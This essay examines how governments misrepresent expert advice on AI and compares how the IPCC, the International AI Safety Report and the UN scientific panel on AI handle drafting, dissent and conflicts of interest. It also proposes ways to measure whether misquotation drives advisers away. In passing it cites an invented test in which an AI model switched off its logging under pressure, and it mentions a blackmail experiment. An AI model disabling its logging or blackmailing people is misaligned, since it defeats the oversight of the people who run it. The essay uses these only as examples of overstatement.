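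Speaking to the public and advising government could compete in some cases. A researcher who spends a week giving television interviews can't spend it giving technical briefings. Experts can also lose their advisory positions for speaking out, as David Nutt did at the UK drugs council. Officials may stop inviting researchers who criticise the industry in public if they decide that such people are campaigners, and a researcher who expects this may feel they have to choose. Some would choose to speak to the public, particularly if they thought the government wasn't listening.

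Evan Hubinger was still working as a safety researcher at Anthropic when he publicly agreed with Coxon. He could still have briefed a senator afterward, but the administration that removed Burns may not want to hear from another Anthropic researcher.

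## Can experts reduce the risk without leaving?

An expert who wants to keep advising a government can try to make misquotation harder, or at least easier to correct. Both are much simpler when the public can read the advice and knows who worded it.

### Who controls the final words

Governments have the most control over wording at the IPCC. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how its reports are produced. Governments and organisations nominate experts, a bureau picks the authors, and the authors try to reach agreement by discussion instead of voting. Where they can't agree, they describe the competing interpretations or state their uncertainty in fixed terms ("very likely", for example, means a probability of at least 90 per cent). Outsiders review the drafts several times. Finally, delegates from the member governments approve the summary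 for policymakers line by line. The long technical chapters don't need line-by-line approval.

Government approval makes the summary hard to disown, because a minister who calls a sentence alarmist has to explain why the government's own delegates approved it. But any delegation can also hold up a sentence it dislikes. In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve a summary on cutting emissions. The economist Robert Stavins, who co-led the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that delegates had cut almost three quarters of the summary's text on the subject because they could agree on nothing longer. He suggested calling the document a summary by policymakers instead of a summary for policymakers. Although the scientists in the room can object to errors, they can't stop governments from removing accurate findings. Approval therefore protects against misquotation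 after publication but allows some selective release before it. Anyone can still look up the missing findings in the chapters.

Approval doesn't bind later governments either, and in January 2026 the United States announced that it was leaving the IPCC. The procedure is also slow. Oweke writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that each round of IPCC reports takes six to seven years, and that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. An AI assessment published today on that timetable would have begun at least two years before ChatGPT was released.

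The International AI Safety Report gives governments a much smaller part. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel for the second edition. The nominees could advise but had no veto, and the independent experts had full discretion over the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, as chair, had authority over the report's scope and the choice of writers. The UK's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so one government is closer to the work than the others. When researchers disagree, the writers describe the disagreement in the text. A government that dislikes the report can say it never agreed to the contents.

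The UN scientific panel is even further from government control. Under its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the panel is to produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus shorter briefs when it thinks them necessary. Governments can give the co-chairs their views at General Assembly meetings up to twice a year, but the resolution does not provide for them to review or approve drafts. The United Nations' *FAQ* adds that the panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". The panel's members say in their preliminary report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) that they have promised not to accept instructions from any government. The staff who help them with drafting answer to the panel on substance, although their administrative employer is the UN's university.

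Governments argued over this independence beforehand. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted some way to guide the panel's administration, while richer countries opposed anything that might let governments influence it. They settled on a vague resolution that left the panel to write its own procedures. But governments kept the power to decide, at a review in 2027, whether the panel's terms of reference should continue. Members who want the panel to survive may choose their words with that in mind.

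The panel handles dissent less well. Its job includes documenting scientific disagreements, but the July report presents a "broad consensus" and notes that no member is expected to endorse every point. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) objects that this smooths over the differences a panel of 40 is bound to have. This is a fair objection, because if ten members doubted a finding, a politician could still attribute it to all 40, and the ten would have no published record of their doubts to point to.

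In the panel's defence, it wrote the report within about three months of first meeting, over one three-day gathering in person and more than 60 online meetings. It also listed subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effects on jobs and whether existing AI rules are effective. That list probably does more to protect members from overstatement on those subjects than a list of dissenters would.

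The ban on recommending policies applies only to the panel. When António Guterres, the secretary-general, launched the July report, he told governments "Do not wait" and "The science is here", according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026). He called this his own message, so he didn't misrepresent anyone. But a listener could easily have mistaken his message for the panel's conclusion, whereas the report describes a dilemma between acting on too little evidence and waiting until it is too late.

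The United States rejected the panel from the start. One of its diplomats complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, the Inquirer reports. The United States would find it harder to make that objection about a text its own delegates had approved.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | A bureau, from nominations | The chair | The General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list |
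| What governments do to the text | Review drafts and approve the summary line by line | Nominate advisers, who have no veto | Give the co-chairs their views; approve nothing |
| Who has the final say | Governments on the summary | Independent experts | The panel |
| How it shows disagreement | Fixed terms for uncertainty; competing interpretations | Description in the text | "Broad consensus", with no dissenters named |
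| How often it reports | Every six to seven years | Roughly every year | Every year, plus briefs |

An adviser who works with either AI body rather than the IPCC is less likely to see a minister rewrite the findings, but probably more likely to see a minister dismiss them as the opinion of a few activists.

### Conflicts of interest on the UN panel

Experts who keep governments away from their text still have to show that nobody else is influencing it. The General Assembly's resolution requires candidates for the UN panel to disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their independence, and to keep doing so if appointed. It also limits the panel to two members of the same nationality or affiliation. It doesn't require the UN to publish the declarations, and it doesn't specify what should happen when one reveals a conflict. The EU's rules for its AI panel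 are more specific, requiring experts to declare anything that others might reasonably perceive as a threat to their independence, including the circumstances of close relatives (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025).

When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Oweke points out that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. In July, Tucker and colleagues noted that the panel had named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and had not published individual members' interests. They added that this was not evidence of capture.

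The sharpest attack on the panel came on 25 September, four days after its brief on the Hugging Face incident. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies the panel was supposed to assess independently. According to Ahmed, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

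That admission is less damning than it sounds, because disclosure rules are meant to bring conflicts into the open, and a small field with a few rich funders will produce plenty of them. What the UN did next matters more. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), a commentary on how institutions manage experts' overlapping roles, presents the panel as an example of good practice. Kahl writes that the UN assessed declarations of interests before nominating anyone and agreed remedies where necessary, including recusal (standing aside from a particular subject). If so, the UN could answer much of the criticism by publishing the declarations and recusals. Readers could then check whether anyone with ties to OpenAI's funders had helped write a brief about OpenAI.

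Kahl writes mainly about Bengio, who sits on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British research programme. The programme awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a non-profit Bengio founded, for a project he leads. When asked about this in the House of Lords, the government replied that the board has no role in choosing grants, but it didn't say what interests the board's members had declared. Kahl stresses that these are questions for the institution, not allegations against Bengio. An adviser who has declared everything can still look evasive if the government doesn't publish the declarations.

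### What governments promise their advisers

Under the UK's *Principles of scientific advice to government*, ministers should not prejudge scientific advice, and they should represent the evidence accurately when they explain a decision, especially one that departs from that advice. But the chief scientific advisers who handle complaints can't punish a minister who breaches the principles. The principles also don't guarantee that advisers will keep their jobs. They were published after Nutt's dismissal, and Polly Taylor resigned because of their requirement for "mutual trust".

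They would have done little for Kate Sang, since Michelle Donelan's accusation was about a social media post, not evidence. Sang brought a libel claim and received damages and a retraction. Of all the formal protections in the disputes described earlier, libel law had the most obvious effect on a politician who misrepresented an adviser. But it protects only reputations, so it offers no remedy when a minister misstates a finding without defaming anyone, for example by saying "Scientists have proved that AI systems switch off their safeguards."

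In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers many of the groups that advise federal agencies. Each group needs a public charter and a fairly balanced membership, and it normally has to announce its meetings, hold them in public and keep minutes. These rules help against selective release and implied endorsement, because anyone can look up what the members discussed and recommended. The General Services Administration oversees the system, but opponents of a committee usually have to sue to get the law enforced.

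Officials can publicize advice long before a court rules on a lawsuit under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. By the time environmental groups sued under the act over the Energy Department's 2025 climate review, the Environmental Protection Agency had already cited the review. The act also leaves officials a lot of freedom over appointments, and it didn't stop Robert F. Kennedy Jr. from dismissing all 17 members of the vaccine committee at once. Nor does it cover a researcher who briefs an official alone, and much of the advice on AI reaches governments that way.

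US agencies also have scientific-integrity policies, which typically bar officials from suppressing or altering findings and allow government scientists to discuss their research. The agencies mostly enforce these policies themselves. In September 2019 President Trump said that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama. Government forecasters in Birmingham told the public that it did not, and their parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, then issued an unsigned statement disavowing what they had said. An outside panel later found that the agency's acting head, Neil Jacobs, had violated its integrity policy. He kept his job, and in 2025 the Senate confirmed him as head of the agency.

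The policy did produce a public finding that the forecasters had been wronged. This probably gave them some comfort, but it was much less likely to deter the next official. In May 2025 Trump also ordered agencies to put a political appointee in charge of handling alleged violations, so a scientist who accuses an agency's leaders of distortion may have to complain to someone those leaders chose. The wide differences between agencies in the 2018 survey of government scientists also suggest that the written rules matter less than the people in charge.

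### A consensus statement from NeurIPS

Bommasani's proposal relies on experts' own profession, instead of governments, to protect them. Bommasani wants NeurIPS, a leading annual AI research conference that more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, to organise statements of what AI researchers agree on about policy, starting with small pilots.

The argument depends on a distinction between producing evidence, summarising it, and forming a consensus about it. Thousands of papers produce evidence, and Bommasani considers the International AI Safety Report the best attempt at summarising it, but nobody is forming a consensus. International summits are too political to do so, because their agenda changes with the governments that attend. In 2023 the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, told the summit in Britain that the risks of AI included threats to humanity as a whole. In 2025 her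 successor, J.D. Vance, told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety.

Such a statement would help most when a politician portrays one researcher's mainstream view as eccentric, or claims that "scientists agree" when they don't. It would help much less when a minister exaggerates one researcher's test result, since a conference can't produce a statement about every experiment. It might also weaken some warnings. Brysse and colleagues suspected that groups of climate scientists were more cautious than their individual members, and a group of thousands could end up endorsing only claims that nobody objects to. If 80 per cent of 16,000 people agreed with a statement, 3,200 would not, so the conference would need to publish the split as well as the conclusion.

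Bommasani admits that the conference relies heavily on AI industry funding and that companies have an interest in AI policy, but thinks it could manage this conflict as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. That may be optimistic, because although reviewers can avoid judging a colleague's paper, excluding all researchers employed by AI companies from a statement on regulating those companies would probably remove many of the people who know most about the subject.

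Bommasani wrote the proposal before the UN panel formed and doubted, in a footnote, whether the panel would survive President Trump's opposition. It has survived so far, but broad agreement among its 40 members does not amount to a consensus of the field.

### What one expert can do

Experts can set some terms before accepting an invitation to advise. The most useful is a short letter listing what the government has and hasn't asked them to assess, which is meant to prevent implied endorsement. When the US Interior Department made seven engineers appear to support a drilling moratorium, it could hardly deny that they had reviewed only the safety recommendations. The letter should also say that the department will show experts any sentence that uses their names. The drilling report went out within hours of the misleading edit, so showing the engineers the new wording would have helped only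 if the department had also promised not to publish without their agreement.

Publishing the full advice guards against selective release and the removal of conditions. Anyone who heard the minister's version could check the advice for the missing 50 runs or the instruction to finish at any cost. Publication also helps other scientists notice distortions that the adviser missed. But it can make discussion less candid, which is why Kamna Patel opposed publishing the advice of the group she chaired. A committee can reduce this problem by publishing its conclusions and reasons but not who said what in the meeting.

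An expert can guard against overstatement by separating what is known from what is extrapolated. In the invented test described earlier, the researcher might write: "The model switched off its logging in 12 of 50 pressured runs. We tested no other models. We suspect that some would do the same, but we have no data." A minister could still claim that all AI systems behave this way, but would have to ignore the statement that no other models were tested.

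Bengio made the same distinction in New York on 21 September 2026, as The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports. He separated what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate" from the evidence, where experts still disagree. He added that "the problem with shouting very loudly" is that other people can shout too. That day's brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also separated findings about the incident from possible futures, but the less restrained press release supplied a headline. Experts who word a report carefully should take as much care over the press release, because far more people will read it.

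Caveats carry risks too. David Sacks attacked Anthropic's blackmail experiment by using the limits that Anthropic itself had described. An expert can also add so many caveats that an official misses the warning, which would be the kind of understatement that Brysse and colleagues described.

Recording dissent protects committee members from a false appearance of unanimity. The best evidence that it works comes from a member of Thuringia's pandemic committee, who said politicians had to give stronger reasons for departing from a unanimous view. This is one person's impression, but it is plausible, because unanimity means more from a committee that admits when it is split. A politician could still quote two dissenters out of 40 and announce that scientists are divided. Reporting how many members disagreed and why makes that harder.

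Finally, an expert can insist on the right to correct misrepresentations publicly. A correction can answer any of the six kinds of misrepresentation, but it works least well against attacks on motives, because people who think a scientist is lying won't believe it. Publishing one's interests beforehand helps more in that case. It is best to agree on the right to correct before joining, because under the UK code a committee member without an agreed exception may have to wait for the chair to speak.

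| Measure | Mainly protects against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written scope | Implied endorsement | Officials may ignore it in a hurry |
| Publication of the full advice | Selective release; removal of conditions | Less candid discussion |
| Separating findings from extrapolation | Overstatement | Opponents can quote the caveats |
| Recorded dissent | Removal of uncertainty | Politicians can exaggerate a small split |
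| Right of public correction | All six, after the event | Ministers may stop asking |
| Published interests | Attacks on motives | Gives critics material |

There is little evidence for any of this. The seven drilling engineers got a written correction within a week and kept trying to influence the policy, but the department might have apologised more slowly if two senators had not been willing to listen to them. Nobody seems to have compared advisers who had these protections with similar advisers who didn't.

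The protections could also make governments less willing to listen. In the simple model of the choice, a right of reply that cut the loss from misrepresentation, *L*, from 8 to 4 raised the highest acceptable chance of misrepresentation from 0.25 to 0.5. But if ministers are wary of an adviser who might contradict them in public, the chance that they use the advice properly, *a*, might fall from 0.3 to 0.2. The limit would then be (0.2 × 10 − 1)/4 = 0.25, so the expert would be no more willing to serve than without the right of reply.

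Advisers most need these terms in secret work, where they are least likely to get them. An agency won't let a scientist publish the full results of a classified test of an AI model's hacking abilities, and may not invite one who asks. A scientist could still ask the agency to agree on a short unclassified summary before anyone speaks about the test, and to let the scientist say publicly when an official departs from it. Accepting would reveal no secrets, but a minister who wanted to exaggerate the result would have a good reason to refuse.

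## What evidence would show that misrepresentation drives experts away?

Politicians sometimes misrepresent experts, and experts sometimes decline to advise governments, but nobody has measured how much misrepresentation contributes to these refusals. Evidence would have to show that experts exposed to misrepresentation accept fewer invitations to advise than they otherwise would. Nobody can observe what a misquoted expert would have done if the minister had quoted them correctly, so researchers have to compare misquoted experts with other people, or with themselves in other circumstances.

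Researchers also have to decide what counts as exposure to misrepresentation. A minister may have misquoted the expert, a close colleague, or someone in the same field whom the expert has only read about, and these could have very different effects. Whoever classifies the incidents should not know which experts later refused to advise. Someone who knows that three advisers resigned after a speech will be tempted to find a misquotation in it. Two people could separately compare each speech with the original finding and drop the cases that are honest disagreements.

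### What a count of resignations misses

A count of resignations misses experts who quietly refuse to advise, including those who finish a report and then decline the next invitation. The count is also hard to interpret without knowing how many advisers normally leave. If ten out of 100 leave in the year after a misquotation, but about ten leave every year, the misquotation may have had no effect.

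*The Chilling Effect* (Kempner, 2008) shows that much of scientists' reaction to political criticism can happen without anyone leaving their job. In 2003, Republican members of the US Congress questioned the value of government health grants, mostly for research on sexual behaviour. All the grants survived. Kempner later surveyed the researchers whose grants had been questioned, and 82 of the 162 replied. Only four said they had changed jobs or careers because of the controversy, but half had removed "red flag" words from later grant applications. One respondent wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". In addition, 17 per cent had dropped studies or chosen not to renew them.

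A tenth of the respondents felt proud to have been on the list of targets, and several called it a badge of honour. Misrepresentation might make some experts more willing to advise, so that they can correct the record. A fair test has to allow for a rise as well as a fall in how often experts agree to advise.

### An invitation log

The most useful evidence would be a government's log of every expert it approached, what each one answered and why. Academic journals already keep similar records, because their software logs researchers' replies to invitations to review papers. Editors had long complained that reviewers were getting harder to find, and usually blamed "reviewer fatigue" from too many requests. According to *Is it becoming harder to secure reviewers for peer review?*, very few people had checked.

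Fox, Albert and Vines (2017), in *Recruitment of reviewers is becoming harder at some journals*, examined the records of six journals in ecology and evolution. The share of invitations that produced a review fell from 56 per cent in 2003 to 37 per cent in 2015 at four of the journals, but did not fall at the other two. If fatigue were the main cause, the average researcher should have been getting more invitations each year, but the journals had mostly found new people to ask. Researchers invited six times in a year agreed less often than those invited once (40 per cent against 56). But acceptance still fell by about as much when Fox and colleagues excluded everyone whom a journal had invited more than once in a year.

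The editors were therefore right about the decline at most of these journals, but probably wrong about the reason. Fox and colleagues could not identify the cause, but suggested possibilities such as heavier workloads and dissatisfaction with commercial publishers. People who believe that misrepresentation is driving experts off government committees could also be wrong about the cause, so a government log should include experts' reasons for refusing.

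Each time officials approach an expert, they could record the date, the expert's field, the type of role, the pay, the time required and whether the advice would be public. They could then add whether the expert accepted, refused, asked for narrower terms or never replied. Non-replies are easy to neglect. One of the ecology journals did not consistently record unanswered invitations until 2007, which affected its apparent acceptance rate. The record should also include informal phone calls, since refusals by phone would otherwise be missed.

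An expert who distrusts a minister is unlikely to say so to the minister's staff. An outside body, such as a national academy, could contact all the experts again a few months later, ask for their reasons in confidence and publish only the totals. Because someone can be both busy and angry, it should let experts give several reasons and say which mattered most.

Officials could also hide a fall in experts' willingness to advise without meaning to. Suppose they used to approach 100 experts, of whom 60 accepted, and that after an incident only 45 of the same 100 would accept. If the officials guess who is angriest and skip 25 of the 55 who would refuse, 45 of the 75 they approach will accept, which is still 60 per cent. To prevent this, the log should include everyone on the officials' original list, including those they skipped.

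### A hypothetical comparison of two fields

Even a perfect log would show only that acceptance had fallen. Researchers need a comparison group to estimate how much of the fall was due to misrepresentation. In the following invented example, a minister badly misrepresents a finding in one field, and nothing similar happens in another.

| | Acceptance before | Acceptance after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
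| Affected field | 60% | 45% | −15 points |
| Comparison field | 60% | 57% | −3 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | −12 points |

Acceptance also fell slightly in the comparison field, perhaps because scientists everywhere had become busier. Subtracting that change leaves an estimated effect of minus 12 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

The estimate is correct only if the two fields would have changed alike without the incident, with acceptance in the affected field also falling to 57 per cent. If a company had hired many of that field's leading researchers in the same month, the estimate would include some refusals caused by the company rather than the minister. Researchers usually look for this problem by checking whether the two groups moved together in earlier years. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) explain in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*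 why that isn't enough. Boys and girls grow at much the same rate until about 13 and then diverge, so comparing their heights before and after that age could wrongly suggest that bar mitzvahs make boys taller. Small samples can also fail to reveal that two groups were already drifting apart.

Roth and colleagues recommend asking how badly the assumption would have to fail before the conclusion changed. Suppose the largest gap that opened between the two fields in any earlier period was 4 points. Ignoring sampling error, an unrelated cause would have to produce a gap three times as large to explain the full 12 points. A reader could then judge whether anything else that happened that year could have had so large an effect.

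The method also assumes that experts did not react early. If they had expected trouble from a newly appointed minister, some might have started refusing before the first misquotation. If this had lowered the "before" figure in the affected field from 60 to 55 per cent, the estimate would have shrunk to minus 7 points, even though the minister had done more damage. Scientists in the comparison field may also have read about the incident. If their 3-point fall was a reaction to it, the true effect in the affected field was 15 points.

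### How many invitations a study would need

A study should have a good chance of detecting an effect of this size if it exists. The usual standard is 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level, which means an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is none. For each of the four acceptance rates, *p*, the researcher calculates p(1 − p), which measures how much individual answers vary. The four results add up to about 0.973. The number of invitations needed in each group is then

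(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.973 / 0.12² ≈ 530

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for the 5 per cent level and 80 per cent power. The study needs about 530 invitations in each field before the incident and another 530 in each afterwards, or 2,120 altogether. Even then, an estimate of minus 12 would have a margin of about 8 points either way. That margin also weakens the reassuring comparison with earlier years, because if the true difference was only 4 points, a gap no larger than the earlier one could explain all of it.

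Filling a 40-member panel takes far fewer invitations, about 67 if 60 per cent of people accept. With 67 invitations in each of the four groups, a study could reliably detect only an effect of about 33 points. Acceptance in the affected field would have to fall from 60 to about 24 per cent, a drop most people would probably notice without statistical analysis.

Researchers could combine logs from many departments and countries, which would also help by covering more incidents. The calculation treats each invitation as a separate event, but everyone in the affected field shares the same incident and the same job market. Even ten thousand invitations after a single speech would show only how experts responded to that speech. Roth and colleagues warn that standard methods can perform poorly when only a few groups are affected, and in this example there is only one.

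A better study would cover many incidents in different fields and years. The researchers would have to compare each newly affected field with fields that had not yet had an incident. If they instead compared it with fields still recovering from earlier incidents, the estimated effect could have the wrong sign.

For AI safety researchers, the best test may be to compare governments. If one government misrepresented their work, a study could track how often the same researchers accepted invitations from that government and from one that had not, over time. High salaries at AI companies would make advising either government less attractive, so they would have little effect on the comparison. Differences between the governments in secrecy or influence would affect it unless they stayed the same throughout the study.

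Politicians occasionally draw researchers into a controversy by accident, which allows a good comparison with similar researchers who were left out. In the dispute that Kempner studied, members of Congress meant to question ten grants, but a staff member sent the National Institutes of Health the wrong document, which listed more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. Kempner surveyed only people named in the controversy. Surveying similar researchers who were not on the list would have helped to show how many would have dropped studies anyway.

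### Choosing between invented posts

Researchers can also study refusals with a conjoint experiment, which doesn't depend on a real case of misrepresentation. In this design, as EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains, people repeatedly choose between two options whose features vary at random. Here the options would be advisory posts in departments with different records, such as one that had misquoted its advisers twice in the past two years and one that had never done so. The posts could also differ in pay, time, whether ministers usually act on the advice, and whether advisers have a right of public reply. Experts should be able to refuse both posts, since a forced choice would show only which post they preferred, not whether they would accept it.

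Because the features vary at random, the departments that misquote people pay as well, on average, as those that don't. Any consistent difference in acceptance must therefore come from the misquoting. Suppose, again hypothetically, that experts accept the following shares of posts:

| | Department quotes accurately | Department has misquoted advisers |
|---|---|---|
| No right of reply | 60% | 40% |
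| Right of reply | 62% | 54% |

A record of misquotation would reduce experts' willingness to advise the department by 20 points without a right of reply, but by only 8 points with one. The right of reply would raise willingness by 14 points for a careless department and by almost nothing for a careful one. These results would be strong evidence that experts worry about misrepresentation specifically. If experts cared mostly about whether ministers acted on the advice, fear of wasting their time would better explain their reluctance.

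People do not always do what they say they would do, and research is divided on how closely the two match. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared survey choices about immigrants with real decisions on citizenship. The best survey design, in which people judged two immigrants side by side, estimated the effects of the immigrants' characteristics to within 2 percentage points on average.

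Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, sent 3,002 applications to real job vacancies in Germany and recorded the responses. Eight weeks later, they showed the same employers nearly identical applicants in a survey. The survey answers did not align well with how the employers had behaved. The criminologist Justin Pickett replied in *Sociological Science* that it was better to ask why the two kinds of experiment sometimes produce different results than to assume the survey must be invalid.

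The most worrying result for a study of advisers is that people's answers about imaginary requests only moderately predicted how they responded to a real one. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (Kmetty and Stefkovics, 2025) asked people in Hungary whether they would give researchers their social media data in various imaginary studies. Nine months later, the same people received a real request. Of the 769 who were eligible, 62 per cent consented but only 21 per cent handed over their data. The correlation between their earlier answers and what they did was 0.28.

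Attitudes were also more closely related to what people said they would do, while demographic characteristics were more closely related to what they did. An experiment with invented advisory posts might similarly exaggerate the importance of attitudes such as distrust and understate practical matters such as whether the expert has small children or a heavy teaching load. However, the gap between words and behaviour could be smaller for advisers, at least until the committee's work begins, because agreeing to join takes one email, whereas handing over data is a tedious technical job.

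Researchers could check by sending the survey first and later looking up who had joined a committee or testified to a legislature. Zhang and Mildenberger (2020), in *Scientists' political behaviors are not driven by individual-level government benefits*, did something similar with 2,119 people who had applied for US science fellowships. Only 23 per cent completed the survey, but political donations are public, so the researchers could look for donations by everyone in the sample. Published membership lists would likewise show which experts had accepted a role, but not who had been invited.

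Governments could run an even better test on real invitations. A department could offer a written right of reply to a randomly chosen half of the experts it invites. If the offer raised acceptance from 60 to 70 per cent, about 350 invitations in each half would usually be enough to detect the difference. Such a rise would suggest that fear of misrepresentation had been keeping experts away, although some might accept because they took the offer as a sign of a well-run department. Even then, the department would have found an inexpensive way to recruit experts.

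### Hiding individual answers in a list

Experts may not want to admit why they turned a government down. As the interviews with pandemic advisers showed, some people withdraw even from a confidential study because they fear being identified. A list experiment protects respondents by never asking for a direct answer.

The researcher randomly divides the sample into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I have spoken to a journalist this year" and "I have worked abroad". The other group sees the same four plus a sensitive one: "I have refused a government advisory role because I expected officials to misrepresent my work." People report only how many statements are true of them, not which ones.

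If the average is 1.80 in the first group and 1.95 in the second, the extra 0.15 must come from the sensitive statement, which implies that it is true of 15 per cent of the people surveyed. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.12

or about 12 percentage points. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 3 to 27 per cent. If the same 1,000 people answered a direct question honestly, the margin would be only about 2 points. Getting the list experiment's margin down to 5 points would take more than 3,000 people in each group.

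There may be too few AI safety researchers for a list experiment. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 leading experts to take a survey and received 51 responses. That is an excellent response rate for this kind of survey, but a list experiment on 51 people would have a margin of error of about 55 percentage points. The method is more practical for scientists in general, but Bienzeisler recruited only 6 per cent of the American scientists approached, and at that rate 1,000 responses would require nearly 17,000 invitations.

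The method also depends on several assumptions, which *The association between Marital Locus of Control and break-up intentions* (2023) explains in its own use of a list to ask about a delicate subject. For example, adding the sensitive statement must not change how people answer the others, and people must count it truthfully. Someone for whom all five statements are true also loses their protection, because the answer "five" reveals that the sensitive one is true. The harmless statements should therefore rarely all be true of the same person.

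*Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (2020) says more bluntly that list experiments have a high likelihood of failure. It also points out that they produce estimates only for a group, so a researcher could not identify the experts who had refused and ask them what happened. Even a precise estimate of 15 per cent would show only how many people gave misrepresentation as their reason, and some of them might have refused anyway because they were too busy.

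### Interviewing the people who refused

With an invitation log, researchers could interview experts who refused, who are missing from most existing studies. They would match each one with an expert in the same field and at a similar career stage who accepted a similar invitation at about the same time, then find out whether each had previously been misrepresented.

Suppose researchers interview 100 pairs of experts, each with one who refused to advise a government and one who accepted. In 55 pairs, both experts or neither had been misrepresented, so these pairs do not help to explain the different decisions. In 30 pairs, only the expert who refused had been misrepresented, and in the other 15, only the expert who accepted had. If misrepresentation made no difference, those 45 pairs should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 15 would happen by chance only about 4 times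 in 100. The odds of refusing would be about twice as high for the misrepresented experts.

Researchers comparing experts who refused to advise the government with experts who accepted should not match them on everything they can measure. If being misquoted makes experts distrust the government, and that distrust makes them refuse, then matching the two groups on distrust would remove much of the effect the researchers are trying to measure.

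Memory is another problem, because an expert who has just turned down a minister has a reason to remember being misquoted, while one who accepted may have decided to forget it. Press reports and official transcripts would be a better record of what the politicians said, but they would miss distortions in private meetings.

The interviewer should begin with open questions and mention misrepresentation only later. Kempner used this order, asking first how the controversy had changed people's research and only then about particular changes. If an expert spends 20 minutes on childcare and travel and agrees that misquotation is a problem only when prompted, it probably wasn't the main reason for staying away. The interviewer could also ask what would have changed the expert's mind. Answering "a promise to show me the press release" rather than "twice the money" would suggest that misrepresentation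 mattered more than pay.

### Measuring caution in advisers' writing

Some experts will accept the invitation but write more timidly, which researchers could look for by counting words. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), a study of economic forecasts, subtracts the number of confident terms, such as "clearly", from the number of hedging terms, such as "might" and "perhaps", and divides the result by the length of the text. A 400-word summary with nine hedging terms and one confident term would score 8/400, or 20 per 1,000 words.

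Counting hedges is easy but crude, since the list of hedges includes "but" and "if". Shao and Sourati (2025), in *Measuring and Analyzing Subjective Uncertainty in Scientific Communications*, tested five methods on 949 life-science sentences that they had labelled by hand. Two language models trained to judge certainty did much better than counting hedges from a list of 540. When they applied the best model to millions of papers, they found that certainty varied a lot between fields and over time. Biologists, for example, sounded less certain than physicists. An advisory report on AI might therefore sound more cautious than one on nuclear physics even if its authors weren't afraid of being misrepresented.

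A fairer comparison would use the same scientists' journal articles on the same findings. Suppose that after an incident the hedging index rises from 14 to 20 for their advisory reports and from 12 to 13 for their articles. Slightly less certain evidence could explain a 1-point rise in both. The other 5 points in the reports would suggest that the scientists had become more careful about what they told the government in particular.

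Even then, the new wording might not be too cautious, because the old wording might have been overconfident. A panel could check by asking its members for anonymous estimates before drafting and comparing these with the published figures. If most members privately put a risk at 20 per cent and the report said "at least 5 per cent", readers would have good reason to ask why. There might be a legitimate explanation, such as a rule that the report should include only what everyone accepts.

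Experts can also avoid a subject altogether, which counting hedges would not detect. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) studied this in *Science under Threat?* after the press reported in early 2025 that US agencies were screening research documents for words such as "diversity" and "climate crisis". They collected 28,081 economics papers released before journal review between 2020 and mid-2026. They compared authors at US universities that depended heavily on federal research money with authors at those that depended on it less.

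Before 2025, the two groups used the flagged words in discussions of gender, race or the environment at similar rates. Afterwards, the share of papers that did so fell by about 2.5 percentage points at the more dependent universities relative to the others, a substantial drop given that only about 11 per cent of all the papers contained such words. About half of the drop came from papers whose main question concerned these subjects, so economists were probably not just replacing words. The drop also appeared among papers that acknowledged no federal funding, which suggests self-censorship more than cancelled grants.

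The result is fairly fragile. The main estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, although a simpler version of the comparison meets it. When Rohner and colleagues classified authors by their own university instead of their whole team's, the estimated drop was only about half as large, and chance could easily explain it. They also say they measured the response to the government's whole change of policy, not to the list of words alone. A study of misrepresentation would face the same difficulty, because a minister who distorts a finding may also cut the research budget around the same time.

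Still, this is the closest existing model for a study of caution among advisers. It has a dated event, a comparison group and several years of earlier data. It also covers about 15,000 papers by US teams, whereas an advisory panel may publish only one report a year.

### Telling the explanations apart

A committee seat can be empty because of misrepresentation, dismissal, better pay elsewhere or falling demand for advice, but the other evidence should differ depending on the cause. If experts are refusing because of misrepresentation, officials should have to send more invitations to fill the same number of seats. If the government has lost interest in advice, it should send fewer invitations, and the people it asks should accept about as often as before.

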